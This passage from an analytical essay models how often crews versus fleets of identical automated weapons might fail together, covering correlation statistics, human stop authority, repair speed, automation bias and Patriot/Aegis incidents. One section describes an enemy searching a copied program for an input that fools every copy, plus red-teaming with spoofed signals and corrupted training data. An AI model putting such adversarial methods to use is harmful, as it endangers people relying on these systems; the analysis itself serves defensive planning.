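For crews in the same kind of situation, a range of about 0.1 to 0.6 seems reasonable. The upper end is close to the estimate for all the Halden tasks. The Halden tasks with sound readings gave between 0 and 0.26, but the zero rested on five failures. Engineering practice gives another reason not to go much below 0.1. Reliability engineers use a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures caused by events that also disable a given other component. When failures are rare, it roughly equals ρ. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) gives a typical range of 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed redundant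 equipment, and higher values for components that share an environment, design or maintenance, much as crews from one school share training and a manual.

For machines running one build, the range of 0.5 to 1 still looks right. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports that two AI agents running the same model both failed on 36.3 per cent of missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6 per cent. Assuming the two had equal error rates, ρ was about 0.92. In some tests one agent handed its work to the other, so the first agent's failure could have caused the second's, but agents that worked separately also failed together.

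### A hundred units

Forces with the same p and ρ can differ in their risk of mass failure, so the calculation also needs the distribution of θ, the share of all possible crews that would err in a given situation. A common choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For each situation, the model draws a value of θ from this distribution, and each unit then errs independently with probability θ. The number of units that err follows a beta-binomial distribution. Nicola and Goyal (1990) proposed this distribution for programs with correlated failures in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*.

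*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the parameters that produce a chosen average and correlation:

α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.3, α is about 0.023 and β is 2.31. The chance that exactly k of n units err is

P(k err) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from n, and B is the beta function, a standard function that statistical software can compute. For a hundred units, adding up the results for k from 50 to 100 gives the chance of mass failure.

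A hundred units with p = 0.01 make one error per situation on average, whatever the correlation. If the units are independent, no unit errs in about 37 per cent of situations. At ρ = 0.3, no unit errs in about 91 per cent of situations, and all the errors fall in the other 9 per cent or so.

The table gives the chance of mass failure in one situation when each unit's error rate is 0.01. Only the last column uses the common-shock model described below.

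| ρ | 10 units, beta-binomial | 100 units, beta-binomial | 100 units, common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00000002 | practically nil | practically nil |
| 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.0000004 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.00007 | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.0055 | 0.0035 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.0085 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A fully correlated fleet (ρ = 1) has a chance of mass failure equal to its error rate. Each figure in the table is therefore the error rate at which such a fleet would have the same chance of mass failure as the crews. To match a hundred crews with ρ = 0.3, the fleet needs about 1/3 of their error rate. It needs about 1/130 of their rate if the crews' ρ is 0.1, and about 5/6 if it is 0.6. The fractions are similar for better crews. For crews that err once in a thousand situations, they are about 1/3 at ρ = 0.3 and about 1/170 at ρ = 0.1.

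Within its likely range, the machines' correlation matters much less than the crews'. A fleet at ρ = 0.5 has a mass failure chance of about 0.7 times its error rate. To match the crews' chance of mass failure, it needs about half their error rate if they are at ρ = 0.3, and about a 95th of it if they are at 0.1. A planner with limited time should therefore spend it measuring the crews' correlation.

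The crews' advantage is also smaller in small groups. With ten crews at ρ = 0.1, mass failure takes five errors and is about twelve times as likely as with a hundred crews. To match the crews' chance of mass failure, a fully correlated fleet of ten machines needs an error rate about 1/11 of theirs, compared with about 1/130 for groups of a hundred.

### How much the choice of model matters

In a common-shock model, which Lagos and Ávila call the "lethal-shock" model, a rare event makes every unit err at once, and the units otherwise err independently. With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the shock has to occur in about one situation in a thousand, which is then the chance of mass failure. This is about 13 times the beta-binomial figure, and a fully correlated fleet would match it with a tenth of the crews' error rate. At ρ = 0.05 the two models' figures differ by a factor of more than a thousand, but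 at ρ = 0.3 they nearly agree.

A larger force does not reduce this risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a similar result for fleets of AI agents built on one model. A bad update, or an input that fools every copy, has the same weight in the fleet's risk however many agents there are. Crews can also face common shocks, as when headquarters sends every battery a false identification.

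Other patterns of difficulty can produce an even wider range of results. In the earlier example with p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.3, each crew has a 31 per cent chance of erring in the 3 per cent of situations that are hard. The chance that at least half of a hundred such crews err is about 1.4 in a million. Now suppose that each crew has a 60 per cent chance of erring in 0.84 per cent of situations and a 0.5 per cent chance in the rest. The error rate and correlation are the same, but the chance that at least half err is about 0.008, which is almost 6,000 times as high and close to the 0.01 of a fully correlated fleet.

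Lagos and Ávila found similar differences in systems of 30 components. They set the beta factor to 50 per cent in several models and calculated how many components fail on average in the first failure event. The averages ranged from 1.94, in the lethal-shock model, to 15, in a model where each shock gives every component an even chance of failing. In the lethal-shock model, most events disable one component and about one in 31 disables all of them. Events that disable at least half the components are more than twice as frequent in the even-chance model. A force can therefore suffer more mass failures from a frequent cause that misleads about half of it than from a rare cause that misleads everyone.

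Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, compared four models of how many borrowers default together, including one based on the beta distribution. With the default rate and correlation fixed, the models diverged only beyond the 99th percentile, so Frey and McNeil thought the choice of model mattered little. That is reasonable for a bank preparing for the worst year in a hundred, but nearly all the mass failures in the table are rarer than that, so they lie in the range where the models diverge.

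A planner most needs to know how often a majority of crews err in the same engagement, and testing crews can establish this only roughly. If a military runs 300 varied engagements and finds none in which most crews err, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.01. Showing that the rate is below 0.0035, the figure for ρ = 0.3, takes about 860 such engagements. Showing that it is below 0.00007, the figure for ρ = 0.1, takes over 40,000, and each engagement needs enough crews to tell whether a majority errs. A military could replay that many engagements through its software but could hardly run them with its crews, so the 130-fold advantage at ρ = 0.1 would remain an inference from a model.

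The military can also change the fleet's chance of mass failure by buying several separately written builds. Two builds of 50 machines each would make mass failure about twice as likely, because half the fleet would fail if either build did. With three equal builds, mass failure requires two of them to fail. If the builds correlate at 0.02, like the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the chance of mass failure is at most about 0.0009. If they correlate at 0.15, like the AI-written programs, it is at most about 0.005. Both are lower than the 0.01 for a single build, provided that each of the three is as good as the single one.

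### Stopping the others in time

The calculation treats errors in one situation as simultaneous, but crews decide at different moments, so the first mistaken shot can serve as a warning. Suppose a situation misleads 60 of 100 crews, who would fire at times spread evenly over ten minutes. If a commander can stop everyone two minutes after the first shot, about 13 crews will have fired. If the order takes eight minutes, about 49 will have fired. Machines running the same build might all fire within seconds, before any order could reach them.

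This advantage applies mainly to errors of action. If a crew mistakenly holds fire against an attack, no first shot draws attention to the mistake, and a crew that realises it late may have lost its target.

Crews that can warn one another can also spread mistakes. A battery that sees its neighbour fire may take the shot as confirmation that the aircraft is hostile. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* derives a related result for AI agents. If agents react to one another, and the strength of their reactions varies with conditions, the fleet has a shared risk that adding agents can't remove, even if every agent runs a different model. The time between crews' decisions therefore helps only if the first message to arrive is a correction.

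Designers can give machines a similar delay. They could let only a few machines fire until a person has checked the result, or make each machine wait for a second look. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, has proposed such "tactical patience", according to Brookings. An unmanned weapon can hold fire or move closer to identify a target, because no one dies if the weapon is lost. A crew defending itself has less freedom to wait. Waiting would harm a fleet most during a fast attack, which is also when commanders most want automation.

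Someone must also have the authority to stop the machines. Branko Ruzic argues in Small Wars Journal that battalion and brigade commanders need clear guidance in advance on when they can switch off AI assistance, and manual procedures to fall back on. Without these, he expects commanders either to let failures spread or to shut down a useful system too hastily. The fallback works only if crews still practise the manual task.

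### Repairing a shared error

A calculation for a single situation leaves out what happens after the first failure. In the software cases, repairs took from two days to two weeks, while American Airlines took more than a year to retrain its pilots. If a situation that triggers mass failure arises once a month on average, a machine flaw that engineers correct two weeks after the first failure causes about 1.5 mass failures in all, while a misunderstanding shared by crews that takes a year to correct causes about 13.

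Over a long war, a fleet of identical machines could therefore suffer fewer mass failures than human crews, even if it is more likely to fail in any one new situation. This assumes that investigators find the cause of a failure equally quickly for both. Software logs may make the cause easier to find for machines, if the military has kept them.

Repair cannot prevent the first failure, which may matter most. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* finds that neither adding agents nor improving detection can lower a fleet's risk of irreversible harm below a certain minimum. Shooting down a large number of friendly aircraft is irreversible in this sense. A planner who could tolerate one mass failure but not ten should give repair speed a lot of weight, while a planner who could not tolerate any should give it almost no weight.

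### An enemy who looks for the error

An enemy can deliberately create situations that would rarely arise by chance. Suppose a program fails on one input in a million and an enemy obtains a copy. Three million random trials on the enemy's own computers would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure, and a guided search would probably need far fewer. The enemy could then present that input to every machine in the fleet, and the failure rate would be close to 100 per cent instead of the one in a million seen in random testing. The attack may still fail in the field if it depends on details that sensor noise obscures.

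An enemy cannot run a crew through three million trials in private, but it can read manuals and watch exercises, which may reveal what most crews will do. Doctrine therefore makes crews more predictable to an enemy as well as to their commanders. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes a 1991 Navy training manual that tells sailors to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and it doesn't give the correct identification signal. If all crews followed this rule, an enemy could trick them into firing on their own aircraft by jamming the signal.

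Crews probably still have the advantage against deception in most cases, because the enemy has to guess how many crews it will fool, whereas with software it can know before the battle. Ruzic wants "red teams", groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, to try false sensor signals, imitated vehicle signatures and corrupted training data, and to have the power to block deployment. The same teams could attack the crews' doctrine. For both crews and machines, the error rate under attack depends on how hard the enemy searches for weaknesses compared with the defender, so a planner should work out a separate break-even for an active enemy.

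### Crews that rely on one automated aid

Most modern crews rely partly on software to assess a situation. If all the crews have the same aid and tend to accept its advice, they can repeat its errors. Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) call this tendency to over-rely on a machine "automation bias".

Suppose that in one situation in a hundred, an aid gives the same wrong advice to all hundred crews in a force. In the first force, 90 per cent of crews accept the wrong advice, and crews err 0.1 per cent of the time when the aid is right, so each crew errs about 1 per cent of the time overall. In the second force, 30 per cent accept the wrong advice, but crews err 1 per cent of the time when the aid is right, so each errs about 1.3 per cent of the time overall. The first force has a slightly lower error rate, but it suffers a mass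 failure in about one situation in a hundred, compared with about two in ten million for the second.

The risk of mass failure depends mostly on whether more than half the crews accept wrong advice. At 40 per cent acceptance, mass failure occurs about three times in 10,000 situations, but at 60 per cent it occurs almost every time the aid is wrong.

The US Army and Navy have encouraged different habits with similar machines. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot air-defence system with the Navy's ship-based equivalent, Aegis. Both can identify targets automatically, recommend an engagement, or fire on their own unless someone stops them.

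| | Army practice with Patriot | Navy practice with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred use | Official guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Sailors' decisions take priority over automatic ones |
| Training | Critics said it relied on rote drills more than judgement | Manuals warn that parts of the system may fail |
| Identifying a target | Operators tended to trust the system's answer | Several qualified sailors take part |

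In some of the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003, the system was in a mode that required a person to approve the shot, and the person approved it, so the approval added little independent judgement. The Army later changed its practice, and Brookings reports that crews can now engage aircraft only in manual mode, though they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically. The new rule therefore protects an aircraft only if the system classifies it as an aircraft. In 2003 the system misclassified one friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and another as a ballistic missile, and the same errors today could lead to a friendly aircraft being engaged automatically.

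The Navy's approach has its own risk. When the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Aegis had correctly identified it as a climbing civilian aircraft, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported a descending military one. Greater trust in the machine might have prevented the shootdown. The two cases fit the pattern in the example, in which trusting crews share the machine's errors and sceptical crews add their own. The comparison rests on a few incidents in different wars, so it can't show how often either happens. It does suggest that how readily crews accept the machine's output depends on policy as well as individual temperament, so crews in the same service may be similarly trusting or sceptical.

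Evidence from forecasting is less worrying, but it comes from people with much more time. In the test of whether forecasters had absorbed language models' errors, Spiro estimated that the crowd moved 2.3 per cent of the way towards the models' answers, beyond its movement towards the truth (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.3 per cent). Even the top of that range is small, but the crowd's forecast was a kind of median, which would hardly move if a minority of forecasters copied a model.

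People and machines may also share errors without any copying. Spiro compared the topics on which the models and the crowd were too high or too low. The two patterns were already similar before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87, but not afterwards. Spiro suggests that the models had learned human biases from their training data. The result is weak because it covers only five topics. Still, an aid trained on human decisions could well repeat mistakes its operators already make, and the operators would see no reason to question it.

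A service can measure how often its crews accept wrong advice much more easily than it can measure rare mass failures. It could plant a wrong recommendation in a simulator and count the crews that follow it. If 12 of 40 crews did so, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 17 to 47 per cent, which is just enough to conclude that most crews would not have followed that recommendation.
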